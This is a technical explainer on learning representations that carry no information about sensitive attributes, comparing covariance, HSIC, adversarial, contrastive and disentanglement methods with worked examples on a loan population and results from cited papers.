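# Separating sensitive from task-relevant information in learned representations, and whether independence can be enforced

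## What it means for a representation to be independent of a sensitive attribute

In representation learning, an encoder converts an input X, such as a loan application, photograph or medical scan, into a vector of numbers Z, called the representation or embedding. Later predictors use Z instead of X. Since about 2013, researchers have tried to build representations that keep the information a task needs but contain no information about a sensitive attribute S. A sensitive attribute is a property, such as sex, race or age, that decisions should not depend on or that people may want to keep private.

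A bank, for instance, might train an encoder on past applications and a task label Y that records whether each applicant repaid. When a new application arrives, the encoder computes Z, and a small predictor, often a linear one, uses Z to forecast Y. A second department can then train its own small predictor on the same vectors for another purpose. Such reuse is routine with foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains once on broad data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) describes hospitals that compute image embeddings once and share them in place of the images, so that each recipient only has to train a small model on them. Every recipient also gets whatever information about S is in Z.

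### Why deleting the sensitive column fails

Dropping S from the input before training does little to remove information about S, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain in the *Classification* chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*. Other features correlate with S and can act as proxies for it. In the United States, for example, visiting pinterest.com correlated slightly with being female. A classifier that combines many such weak clues from a browsing history can guess gender quite accurately. If a model relied on S, a new model trained without it will tend to find the same information spread over the remaining features and behave much like the old one.

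Researchers measure what is left with a probe, a classifier that they train on frozen representations to predict S. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, ran probes on census data from Alabama after taking the sensitive column out. Their yardstick was the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over gender, race and age, the remaining columns gave an AUC of 0.783, and the embedding that an ordinary tabular model computed from them gave 0.746. The encoder had passed most of the proxy signal along. (The paper's table calls these probes linear while its text names XGBoost, a nonlinear method, so the figures don't settle how simple a predictor would suffice.)

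A sensitive attribute can't be removed from an image by deleting a column. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports that a probe recovered sex from the embeddings of four brain-scan models, even though the models had not been trained to recognise it. The probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies for each sex, was between 0.68 and 0.95.

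A probe that predicts S from a representation shows that the representation contains information about S, but a failed probe is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a stronger classifier might still succeed. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) likewise warns against inferring safety from probe accuracy. This asymmetry is one reason to define "carrying nothing about S" exactly.

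### Zero covariance, independence, and independence given the task label

The numerical examples from here on use a population of 1,000 loan applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. In total, 300 people in group A and 200 in group B repay, so the base-rate gap is 20 percentage points. Y is 1 for those who repay and 0 for the rest.

The weakest of the three requirements that people tend to run together is zero covariance. With S coded as 1 for group A and 0 for group B, it reads

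Cov(Z, S) = E[ZS] − E[Z]E[S] = 0,

for every coordinate of Z. With two groups this amounts to equal averages, E[Z | S = A] = E[Z | S = B]. As He and colleagues explain, the condition holds exactly when no linear predictor of S from Z can beat a constant guess, a property with the name linear guardedness. It puts no limit on nonlinear predictors.

Independence, written Z ⊥ S, asks for the whole distribution of Z to match:

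P(Z ∈ R | S = A) = P(Z ∈ R | S = B) for every region R.

Equivalently, the mutual information between Z and S is zero. For discrete variables that quantity is

I(Z; S) = Σ P(z, s) log₂ [P(z, s) / (P(z)P(s))],

and it gives the number of bits by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about S.

Conditional independence, Z ⊥ S | Y, asks for the match only among people with the same task label:

Among examples with the same label Y, the representation Z is equally likely to fall in region R whether the sensitive attribute S is A or B: P(Z ∈ R | S = A, Y = y) = P(Z ∈ R | S = B, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

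Two of these requirements carry over to decisions. Shi, Kong and Jiang (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, give the reason: a prediction Ŷ = g(Z) is a function of Z alone, so it inherits whatever independence Z has. If Z is independent of S, every predictor on top of it satisfies demographic parity,

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B),

and the demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the two sides. If Z is independent of S given Y, every predictor satisfies equalized odds,

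P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = B) for y = 0 and y = 1,

which means equal true-positive and equal false-positive rates. The inheritance runs one way only. A single predictor that happens to satisfy parity is no evidence that Z is independent of S, since the next predictor may use Z differently.

Zero covariance between the representation and the sensitive attribute guarantees neither criterion. It gives every linear score the same average in both groups, but a bank approves people whose scores exceed a threshold, and groups with equal averages can have very different shares of people above that threshold.

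Three ways of reducing each loan applicant to a single number show how much the requirements differ. The repayment code sets Z = Y, so it predicts repayment perfectly. The quota code gives a 1 to 250 people in each group and a 0 to everyone else. In group A, all 250 repay, while in group B, the 250 are the 200 people who repay plus 50 who don't. The spread code ignores repayment and gives +1 to half of group A, −1 to the other half, and 0 to everyone in group B.

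| | Repayment code | Quota code | Spread code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero covariance | no | yes | yes |
| Independence | no | yes | no |
| Independence given Y | yes | no | no |
| Largest parity gap a predictor on Z can have | 20 points | 0 points | 100 points |
| Mutual information with the group | 0.029 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A representation can have zero covariance with the sensitive attribute and still determine it completely. In the spread code, both groups average 0, but squaring Z identifies every applicant's group.

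The 0.029 bits in the first column are the reduction in uncertainty about a person's group from seeing Z. Without Z, the two groups are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Of the 500 people who repay, 300 belong to group A, and of the 500 who don't, 300 belong to group B. Either way, seeing Z changes the odds to 60 to 40, which leaves −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.971 bits of uncertainty, about 0.029 less than before. Even this small amount of mutual information goes with a parity gap of 20 points (60% approvals against 40%), so a report of "almost zero" mutual information is not reassuring about decisions unless one works out the gap it allows.

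The quota code reaches parity by refusing 50 people in group A who would have repaid and approving 50 in group B who won't repay. Its true-positive rates are 83% for group A and 100% for group B, so it violates equalized odds. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) observe in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that parity makes some error of this kind unavoidable whenever Y and S correlate.

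No Z that is informative about repayment can satisfy both independence and conditional independence here. Under conditional independence, the distribution of Z in each group is a mixture of the same two distributions, one for people who repay and one for people who don't, weighted 60/40 in group A and 40/60 in group B. The mixtures are equal only if those two distributions are the same, in which case Z carries no information about repayment.

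Plain independence and independence given the label conflict on a population like the loan applicants, so it matters which one a method is meant to enforce, and papers are not always clear about this. Kenfack and colleagues define a fair representation as one with Z ⊥ S | Y. But their training procedure penalises the encoder whenever a second output can predict S from Z without seeing the label. This pushes the representation towards plain independence, which is also what their probes test.

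### Fair decisions and private attributes

People want Z to be free of S so that decisions treat groups fairly and so that whoever receives Z cannot find out S. A method can achieve one of these aims without achieving the other.

The privacy aim is clearest when people share a representation instead of their raw data. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who sends a face image to a verification service, which could use it to infer their race. Sending only Z is supposed to prevent that. But the service has to learn the task label, so it also learns anything that can be inferred from the label. Stadler and colleagues call this the fundamental leakage of the task. Among the loan applicants, anyone who knows who repaid can guess "A" for those who did and "B" for the others, and will be right for 600 of the 1,000.

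For yes/no decisions the two aims partly coincide. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, prove that an attacker who sees only the decisions can reach a balanced accuracy of at most

½ (1 + demographic parity gap)

when guessing S. A gap of 20 points allows 60%, in agreement with the count above, and a gap of zero leaves the attacker guessing. Demographic parity therefore protects S against this attacker. Equalized odds does not: the perfect predictor of repayment satisfies it exactly, and the attacker still gets 60%. In practice the protection from fairness training may also be uneven. *Dikaios* (2022) reports that it varied widely as the proportions of the groups changed. And the formula covers decisions only. Someone who holds Z itself may learn far more.

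Hiding S also does not guarantee fair decisions. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other. Parity holds, and a hiring decision carries no information about the applicant's group, but the carelessly selected group will perform worse on average and acquire a bad track record.

Decisions can also become fairer while S remains predictable from the representation, as happened in a study of chest X-rays. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, took embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder for radiology images, and removed the sex, race and age information that a linear predictor can use. They then compared how often a diagnostic model called sick patients healthy. The gap between the rate for patients under 40 and the lower rate for the largest age group fell from 0.136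 to 0.101. A nonlinear probe could still predict age group with an AUC of 0.692 and sex with an AUC of 0.994. With a different encoder, BiomedCLIP, the same gap fell further, from 0.167 to 0.054, but all of these averages come from only three training runs. Askari and Golnari set out to study "privacy" in a different sense, whether an attacker can tell that a patient's record was in the training data, and the erasure did not change that risk.

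### The aim of a cleaned representation that anyone can reuse

Much of this work takes its aim from *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), which divides the task between two parties. An impartial party, perhaps a regulator, builds the map from people to representations and ensures that it removes group membership. A vendor then sees only the representations and may pursue any objective. Zemel and colleagues argued that a sanitised representation Z can turn any classification algorithm into a fair one "in a blackbox fashion". *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) divides the task in the same way, between a data producer who cleans the data and a data user who gets only the cleaned version.

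The strength of this guarantee depends on who uses the representation. Lechner and colleagues distinguish users who want accuracy, users who want fairness, and malicious users who want to discriminate. Protecting against malicious users is the most demanding, because every classifier that anyone could build on Z has to be fair. If Z is fully independent of the sensitive attribute, every such classifier satisfies demographic parity, at least on the population where the independence holds. Lechner and colleagues dispute that a fixed representation can maintain this on other populations.

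The 2013 system assigned each person probabilities over a few prototypes, which are typical points in the input space. It was trained to make the average probability of each prototype equal across the two groups, preserve the rest of the input, and predict Y. On census data with gender as S, the largest difference between the groups on any prototype was 0.0027. Zemel and colleagues then took the representation they had trained to predict income and used it to predict age. Compared with a predictor on the raw data, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the parity gap shrank by more than 97%.

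These are good numbers, but they don't fully support the black-box claim. If the vendor receives one prototype drawn at random according to a person's probabilities, equal averages make that prototype independent of S. But in the reuse experiment, the second predictor received the probabilities themselves, and for those, equal averages guarantee only zero covariance with S. Zemel and colleagues used a linear predictor, which can get little information about S from such probabilities, but a nonlinear one might get much more. They also used a linear predictor to test whether S could still be predicted from Z, and acknowledged that the result was specific to that way of predicting S. They left open what to do when the task label correlates with group membership, as it does among the loan applicants.

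Later work takes four approaches. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, argue that sensitive information should have its own part of Z, which a user can discard while keeping the rest. Others object that some information bears on both S and Y, and add a shared part to hold it. A third group leaves the encoder unchanged and erases S from the finished vectors. Stadler and colleagues and He and colleagues argue instead that full independence is the wrong target, and that the goal should be a Z that reveals no more about S than the task label already does.

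## How training losses measure and reduce dependence

Most attempts to keep information about S out of Z add a second term to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ D(Z, S).

L_task is the usual error in predicting Y, D is a measure of how strongly Z depends on S, and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. At each training step, the program draws a batch of records, computes both terms and adjusts the encoder slightly to reduce their weighted sum. D must therefore be possible to estimate from perhaps a hundred records, and it must change smoothly as the encoder changes. Popular measures differ greatly in what a value of zero implies about whether Z depends on S.

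Four records are enough to show most of the differences. Suppose that Z is a single number, with the values

z = 0, 0, 1, −1 for records with S = 0, 0, 1, 1.

This is a small version of the spread code from the loan example. Squaring z gives S exactly, so a good measure of dependence should be clearly above zero here.

### Covariance and orthogonality penalties

The cheapest penalty is the squared covariance between S and each coordinate of Z, added up:

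D_cov = Σ_j Cov(Z_j, S)².

A value of zero proves only linear guardedness. The penalty is already zero for the four records, as it is for the spread code. Its gradient is also zero, so the penalty does not change this encoder during training. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses the same quantity as its example of a measure that misses nonlinear dependence.

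Models that split Z into a non-sensitive vector u and a sensitive vector v often have an orthogonality penalty instead. Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *FairNVT*, average the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors over the n records in a batch:

D_orth = (1/n) Σ_i [u_i · v_i / (‖u_i‖ ‖v_i‖)]².

When the squared-cosine term is zero, u and v are perpendicular for every record. Perpendicularity describes the geometry of each record's two vectors, whereas independence concerns how their values vary together across records, so neither implies the other. If S is coded as ±1, with u = (S, 0) and v = (0, S), the vectors are perpendicular for every record, yet each reveals S completely. Two independent coin flips coded as ±1 and treated as one-dimensional vectors always lie on the same line, so their squared cosine is 1. Tang and colleagues add a second term, HSIC, that does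 measure dependence.

Sarhan, Navab and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations*, describe orthogonality as a relaxed substitute for independence. They pull the two parts of the representation towards normal distributions with perpendicular means, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Pulling each part towards a fixed distribution limits how much information it can hold about the input. Making the means perpendicular adds little, because shifting every point by the same amount doesn't change the information they carry.

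Another version of the penalty, used in the 2021 debiasing method EnD, compares different people. It penalises the absolute inner product between the normalised vectors of people who share the same S. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (Nicollier, Pic and colleagues, 2026) shows that this spreads each group evenly over directions but doesn't guarantee independence. For example, in two dimensions, the penalty is at its minimum when a group's points are spread evenly over both ends of two perpendicular axes. If one group occupies the horizontal and vertical axes and the other occupies the two diagonals, both groups reach the minimum, yet any single point is enough to identify its group.

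### Adversaries and gradient reversal

An adversary is a second network that receives Z and tries to predict S. Its parameters change to reduce its own prediction error, L_adv, while the encoder's parameters change to reduce

L_task − λ L_adv.

Gradient reversal, a technique from domain adaptation, updates the encoder and the adversary in one pass. A layer between them leaves Z unchanged during the forward computation and multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation. If raising a coordinate of Z would help the adversary, the encoder's update lowers it.

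If L_adv is the adversary's cross-entropy (its average log-loss) and H(S) is the uncertainty about S before anyone sees Z, then

I(Z; S) ≥ H(S) − L_adv.

If an adversary does no better than chance, the right-hand side is zero and the inequality shows only that mutual information isn't negative. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, regard this as the basic defect of the approach, because the goal is to cap the information but adversarial training pushes down a lower bound on it. The bound is tight only if the adversary is the best possible predictor. With four records and a logistic-regression adversary, the best weight on z is zero, so the adversary outputs ½ for every record and the encoder gets no gradient. An adversary with two hidden units could compute |z| and find S.

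So the outcome depends on which adversary the designer picked. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) extends this complaint to any method that defines success as the failure of a chosen adversary or probe.

### Total correlation

Total correlation measures whether the parts of a representation depend on one another. For parts Z₁, …, Z_k it is

TC = KL( p(z₁, …, z_k) ‖ p(z₁) ⋯ p(z_k) ),

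where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio between two distributions. With two parts, it equals their mutual information.

Nobody can write down these distributions for a neural network, so a discriminator estimates the ratio. At each step, the program makes a fake set of vectors from the real ones in a batch by shuffling each part separately between records, so that one person's u is paired with another person's v. The discriminator learns to tell the two sets apart. If D is its estimated probability that a vector is real, log[D / (1 − D)] estimates the log-ratio, and the average over real vectors estimates the total correlation. Training then updates the encoder to lower that average. Creager and colleagues use a penalty of this kind.

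In the four-record example, with z and S as the parts, the pair (0, 0) makes up half of the real pairs and a quarter of the shuffled ones. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are also each twice as common among the real pairs as among the shuffled ones. An ideal discriminator therefore outputs ⅔ for every real pair, the ratio is 2, and the total correlation is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is all the information in S.

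Zero total correlation proves that the parts are independent of one another, but the non-sensitive part may still depend on S. If the "sensitive" part were pure noise, total correlation would be zero even if the other part encoded S. To ensure that it doesn't, the sensitive part must also determine S, which is why these models train it to predict S. A discriminator too weak to detect the shuffling also gives an estimate near zero, whether or not the parts are independent.

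### How a cap on mutual information limits the parity gap

Mutual information has an advantage as a target, because a cap on it limits every later classifier. Gupta and colleagues prove this for two groups. Let π be the share of one group and Δ the demographic parity gap of any classifier that sees only Z. Then

I(Z; S) ≥ (1 − π) f(πΔ) + π f((1 − π)Δ),

with information in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats) and

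f(V) = max{ ln[(2 + V)/(2 − V)] − 2V/(2 + V), V²/2 + V⁴/36 + V⁶/288 }.

The proof starts from the distance V = ∫ |p(z | S = 1) − p(z | S = 0)| dz. A classifier approves each z with a probability between 0 and 1, so its parity gap Δ is at most V. I(Z; S) is the weighted average of the KL divergences from each group's distribution to the overall distribution. The two groups' distributions lie at distances πV and (1 − π)V from the overall distribution, and by a known inequality, each KL divergence is at least f of the corresponding distance. Because f is increasing, the resulting lower bound on I(Z; S) still holds when Δ replaces V.

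For small gaps, the right-hand side is close to π(1 − π)Δ²/2, so the permitted gap shrinks only with the square root of the mutual information. The repayment code from the loan example had 0.029 bits of mutual information. The theorem permits a gap of up to 40 points at that value, but the actual maximum was 20.

The factor of two comes from the first step of the proof. A classifier can add to its gap only where one group's density exceeds the other's, so the gap is at most V/2. With that correction, the limit for the repayment code is 20.05 points, almost exactly the true gap. Still, guaranteeing a gap below 5 points with equal groups requires less than 0.0018 bits of information (0.00045 under the theorem as stated). If one group is 5% of the population, the gap can be more than twice as large for the same amount of information.

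The theorem applies to the true mutual information, which training can only estimate. Gupta and colleagues' estimate relies on contrastive learning, so it is described below, after the contrastive losses.

### HSIC and maximum mean discrepancy

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) extends covariance to nonlinear functions. Akbari and colleagues explain it as a search for smooth functions f(Z) and g(S) with a large covariance. Without the smoothness restriction, the search would find spurious patterns in any finite sample. HSIC sums the squared covariances over all the independent directions in that search. It is in effect an adversary whose optimum can be computed with a formula, so no second network has to be trained.

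A kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two values are, determines which functions the search includes. Tang and colleagues compute

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (n − 1)².

K contains the similarities between representations, K_ij = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how near two points must be to count as similar. L_ij is 1 if records i and j have the same S and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by H on both sides subtracts row and column averages. (Akbari and colleagues divide by n² instead, which makes no difference in large samples.)

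For the four records, centring L makes its entries +½ for pairs in the same group and −½ for pairs in different groups. The trace is then half the difference between total similarity within groups and total similarity across groups.

- With the linear kernel K_ij = z_i z_j, both totals are zero, and so is HSIC.
- With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, similarity is 1 for equal values, 0.607 at distance 1 and 0.135 at distance 2. The total within groups is 4 + 2.271 = 6.271, and the total across groups is 8 × 0.607 = 4.852. Half the difference is 0.709, and dividing by 9 gives 0.079.

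A population value of zero proves independence if both kernels are "characteristic", meaning they can distinguish any two distributions. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, unlike the linear kernel.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the groups directly:

MMD² = average similarity within group 0 + average similarity within group 1 − 2 × average similarity across groups.

Here it is 1 + 0.568 − 1.213 = 0.355. For two groups and the equality kernel on S, HSIC equals 2π²(1 − π)² MMD² when one divides by n². The scaling factor is 0.125 for equal groups but 0.0045 if one group makes up 5% of the data. A fixed weight λ on HSIC therefore penalises the same discrepancy about 28 times less in the second case. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025) draws equal numbers from each group for every batch and uses a normalised relative of HSIC. Sampling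 equally doesn't change the target, because whether two groups have the same distribution of Z doesn't depend on their sizes.

Nicollier and colleagues use MMD to compare each group with a fixed target, such as a standard normal distribution, instead of with the other group. If every group matches the target exactly, Z is independent of S. They tested this on images of handwritten digits with one of two background colours, where S was the colour. When they matched only the overall distribution to the target, the colour could still be predicted from Z with 100% accuracy. Matching each group reduced this to 70.2% with a normal target and 74.0% with a uniform distribution on a sphere, without reducing accuracy on the digits. Guessing the colour would give 50%, so training fell far short of the exact match that guarantees independence.

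### Contrastive losses

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to recognise which items belong together. For each record, the program makes two altered versions, for instance two crops of a photograph, with representations z_i and z_i′. The standard loss, InfoNCE, is

L_i = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_i′)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(z_i, z_j′)/τ) ],

where sim is usually cosine similarity and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates near matches from distant ones. The other records in the sum are the negatives. The loss is low when z_i is closer to its own partner than to the negatives.

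Knowing S helps an encoder pick the anchor's match from the candidates. With 128 candidates, half of them women, an encoder that recorded only sex would narrow them to 64, a gain of 1 bit. *Conditional Contrastive Learning* (Tsai, Ma and colleagues, 2021) removes that advantage by choosing a value of S and drawing the whole batch from records that have it, so knowing S no longer rules out any candidates. The next batch may use another value. Minimizing the loss then raises a lower bound on I(Z; Z′ | S), the information that the two versions share beyond S.

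A training loss can remove the advantage of encoding S without penalising it. In most contrastive systems, the loss is computed on the output of a small network, called a head, on top of the encoder. If S were appended to the encoder's output as another coordinate and the head ignored it, the loss would be exactly the same, so a low loss is not evidence that the encoder's output is independent of S.

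On 100 hours of English speech from 251 speakers, Tsai and colleagues identified the speaker from ordinary contrastive representations 93.4% of the time. Drawing negatives from the same speaker reduced this to 71.2%, still far above the less than 1% expected from guessing. Recognition of speech sounds improved slightly, from 63.6% to 64.3%. Their experiments on census and credit data also explicitly limited the information about S, so those results don't isolate the effect of same-S negatives.

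Nicollier and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about the head's output. They analyse the version of FSCL, a 2022 contrastive method, that needs no task labels. They show that pushing members of the same group apart on a sphere approximately makes each group uniform over it. If both groups became exactly uniform, the head's output would be independent of S. On celebrity photographs, with sex as S and "attractive" as Y, this version left an equalized-odds gap of 20.4 points, compared with 31.4 for the training that matched only the overall distribution. Their own explicit matching reduced the gap to 6.5 points, but its accuracy was lower (75.7% against 80.4% for FSCL).

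#### Gupta and colleagues' contrastive estimate

Gupta and colleagues supply the missing penalty. Their encoder computes Z from X plus random noise, so once X is known, S gives no further information about Z. It follows that

I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S).

The first term penalizes the encoder for all the information it keeps about the input. The second cancels the part of that penalty due to information that distinguishes people with the same S, leaving only the penalty for information about S.

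To get an upper bound on the whole, they need an upper bound on the first term and a lower bound on the second. For the first they use the average KL divergence from the encoder's output distribution to a standard normal. For the second they use a contrastive score with same-S negatives. A training step then goes as follows:

1. The encoder produces a mean and a spread for each record and draws Z from that normal distribution.
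2. A predictor that receives both Z and S forecasts Y. Since it already has S, the encoder gains nothing on this task by repeating S in Z.
3. The program computes the KL term.
4. For each record it gathers all representations in the batch with the same S and scores how well the record's input picks out its own Z.
5. It adds the prediction error and the KL term and subtracts the contrastive score, with weights on the last two.

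In its original form, this estimate is an upper bound on I(Z; S), so unlike an adversary, it doesn't understate the dependence. But Gupta and colleagues found that results improved when they doubled the weight of the contrastive term, which is subtracted, and the sum is then no longer an upper bound. The parity theorem still holds for the resulting representation, but the training loss no longer guarantees a limit on the parity gap.

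The method did well in experiments. Gupta and colleagues scored each method by the range of parity and accuracy combinations it made achievable, with a maximum score of 1. On census data, their method scored 0.309 when the later classifier was logistic regression and 0.303 when it was a random forest. LAFTR, an adversarial method, fell from 0.235 with logistic regression to 0.089 with a random forest. This drop would be expected if LAFTR had hidden S only from simple classifiers.

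#### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Several recent variants change the positive pairs. *FairContrast* (2025) sometimes pairs an anchor that has the favourable label with a person from the other group who has the same label. How often this happens depends on the data. Among the loan applicants who repaid, 48% of random pairs would cross groups, but only 9.5% would if the groups were split 95/5. The pairing brings the groups' representations closer together among people with Y = 1 and doesn't directly constrain the rest.

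*FairNet* (2025) reduces the distance between minority and majority examples within each task class, and argues that the two distributions then approach each other. This is certain only if the average distance between such pairs reaches zero. Everyone in a class would then have the same representation, which satisfies independence given Y but leaves nothing for a different task to use. At larger distances, the loss can also fall because each group becomes more compact, even if the groups don't move closer together.

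*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) uses a contrastive loss as a proxy for the information a representation carries about the sensitive attribute S beyond what the label Y provides. It computes the loss separately within each value of Y and uses S to define the pairs. The paper treats this as a baseline for a method that penalises the conditional information directly. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) chooses negative examples by demographic group, which it describes as unexplored in face recognition.

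### Batch size, bandwidth and unstable adversaries

The proofs above apply to a whole population, but training uses one batch at a time. With only four records, the HSIC of 0.079 is not evidence of dependence, because shuffling S among them gives either 0.079 or 0.096. With 64 records in the same proportions, HSIC is 0.046 with the true labels and averages 0.0025 with shuffled labels, so the dependence is detectable. The problem returns even in large batches when a group has few members. Nicollier and colleagues leave out any group with a single member in the batch, and keep a term for the overall distribution because the group estimates can be noisy.

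HSIC depends just as much on the kernel's bandwidth. For the four records, it is 0.079 at width 1 but 0.000017 at width 10, although z determines S in both cases. With a wide kernel, HSIC reflects little besides the difference between the groups' averages. With a very narrow kernel, each point is similar only to itself, so any four distinct values would give 0.222, regardless of which two were in each group. A small HSIC therefore doesn't imply a small parity gap.

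With M candidates, the contrastive score can't exceed log₂ M bits, which is 7 bits for 128 candidates. So if an encoder keeps 10 bits about its input, Gupta and colleagues' estimate of the information about S can't fall below 3 bits (with the original weights), even if the true value is zero. Using negatives with the same S also requires enough records for each value of S. *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (Tsai, Li and colleagues, 2022) handles rare and continuous attributes by weighting all records by similarity, so that an 80-year-old's negatives come mostly from people aged 70 to 90. On digits with continuously varying background colours, this did about as well as sorting the colours into ten clusters, with 86.4% against 85.9% accuracy on the digits and nearly the same error in predicting the colour.

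Another problem with adversarial training is that its two networks keep changing in response to each other. Gupta and colleagues note that most methods give the adversary only one or a few updates per round, so the encoder often trains against an adversary that is far from optimal. Sarhan and colleagues report that such training sometimes fails to converge. An encoder that maximises the adversary's error can also overshoot, because if the adversary is wrong every time, anyone can recover S by reversing its answers.

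Sarhan and colleagues therefore train the encoder to make the adversary's output uniform, which is 50/50 for two groups. This suits balanced groups better than unbalanced ones. In the celebrity photographs that Tang and colleagues use, 77% of people are in the larger age group, so a well-trained adversary would output 77/23 if Z were fully independent of S. Sarhan and colleagues also train their adversary to recognise S only from the sensitive part of the representation, while the loss for the other part falls as the adversary's output for that part approaches uniform. Because the adversary is never trained to find S in that other part, a uniform output is weaker evidence of independence than an ordinary adversary's failure to predict S.

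## The view that sensitive information should have its own part of the representation

A penalty on the whole of Z often conflicts with another term in the same loss. For instance, reconstructing a photograph of a face from Z requires information about sex, which the penalty pushes the encoder to discard. Advocates of a two-part split remove this conflict by dividing Z into a non-sensitive part u and a sensitive part v. They train v to predict S, train u to be independent of v, and give later predictors only u. The encoder can then keep everything about the face, as long as the information about sex ends up in v.

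A split also lets people decide after training whether to use the sensitive information, whereas erasure removes it for everyone. A hospital might give u alone to one research group and both parts to another whose medical question depends on sex. And v can have a separate coordinate for each of several attributes, so a user drops only the coordinates for the attributes they must ignore, such as race and age. Ten attributes allow 1,023 such combinations, and without a split each might need its own encoder. The encoder needs S only during training, so nobody has to record a new person's race or age. Creager and colleagues stress this because legal restrictions often make such data hard to collect.

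### The flexibly fair autoencoder

Creager and colleagues built their split on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that learns by compressing inputs and reconstructing them. Its encoder computes a mean and a spread for each coordinate of Z and draws Z from the corresponding normal distribution. A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the input x from that draw. Training maximises

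E[log p(x | z)] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the encoder's distribution q(z | x) close to a fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard normal, which limits how much information Z can carry about x. Two variants, β-VAE and FactorVAE, are designed to make each coordinate of Z correspond to one cause of variation, such as shape or position, without using labels for S. β-VAE multiplies the second term by a number above 1, and FactorVAE adds a penalty on the total correlation of the coordinates.

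The flexibly fair VAE does use them. For several yes/no attributes S₁, S₂, …, it maximises

E[log p(x | u, v)] + α Σ_j E[log p(s_j | v_j)] − γ KL( q(u, v) ‖ q(u) Π_j q(v_j) ) − KL( q(u, v | x) ‖ p(u, v) ).

The first term is reconstruction again. The decoder receives both u and v, so this term does not penalise information about S in either part. The second term trains the encoder to put that information in v. Each attribute has its own coordinate v_j, and the model treats 1/(1 + e^(−v_j)) as the probability that S_j = 1. The prediction uses v_j directly, without a further network, so v_j itself has to carry the information. The third term is the total-correlation penalty, which a discriminator estimates. It penalises dependence between u and each v_j, and among the v_j, but lets the coordinates of u depend on one another, since nobody will need to remove them separately. The last term is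 the usual penalty on the difference between the encoder's output and p(u, v).

A user ignores S_j by dropping v_j or replacing it with random noise. To ignore a subgroup defined by two attributes together, the user drops both coordinates.

Zero total correlation makes u independent of S_j only if v_j contains everything x reveals about S_j, which requires the model's probability for S_j to equal the true probability given x. Otherwise v_j lacks some of this information, and u can contain it without any penalty.

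Correlated attributes cause a different problem. Suppose two attributes each divide the population in half and agree for 60% of people. If v₁ and v₂ determine them exactly, the two coordinates share 0.029 bits of information, as group and repayment do among the loan applicants, so the third term can't reach zero. Training has to give up some accuracy or independence. If it keeps the accuracy, a user who drops v₁ and keeps v₂ can still guess S₁ correctly 60% of the time.

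### Results on shapes, neighbourhoods and faces

Creager and colleagues tested the model by freezing the encoder, dropping the relevant coordinates and training a small neural network to predict a label not used to train the encoder. For the baselines, which had no coordinates designated for S, they dropped the coordinate most correlated with each attribute.

The first dataset was dSprites, which contains images of white shapes on a black background. Shape, size and position vary independently in the original. Creager and colleagues resampled it so that shape correlated with horizontal position, then treated shape and size as sensitive and position as the task label. For size, which was unrelated to position, every model was accurate and had a small parity gap. For shape, the flexibly fair VAE removed almost the whole gap with very little loss of accuracy, while no baseline reduced it by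 more than about 5 points. The flexibly fair VAE also matched or beat the baselines almost everywhere on combinations of shape and size.

This experiment is also some of the best evidence that giving S its own part of the representation helps remove it from the rest. As α, the weight on predicting S from v, increased, shape became easier to predict from its own coordinate and harder to predict from the others. The total correlation penalty was much less effective without this prediction term.

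The results were weaker on real data. Communities and Crime contains about 120 statistics on each of 1,994 neighbourhoods. The task was to predict violent crime, and the sensitive attributes, which correlate with one another, were the share of Black residents, their average income, and the share of residents who spoke English poorly. The flexibly fair VAE was generally more accurate than the baselines, but not for every combination of these attributes. Creager and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the extra information in the labels for S, which the baselines didn't receive, so the comparison only partly tests the split.

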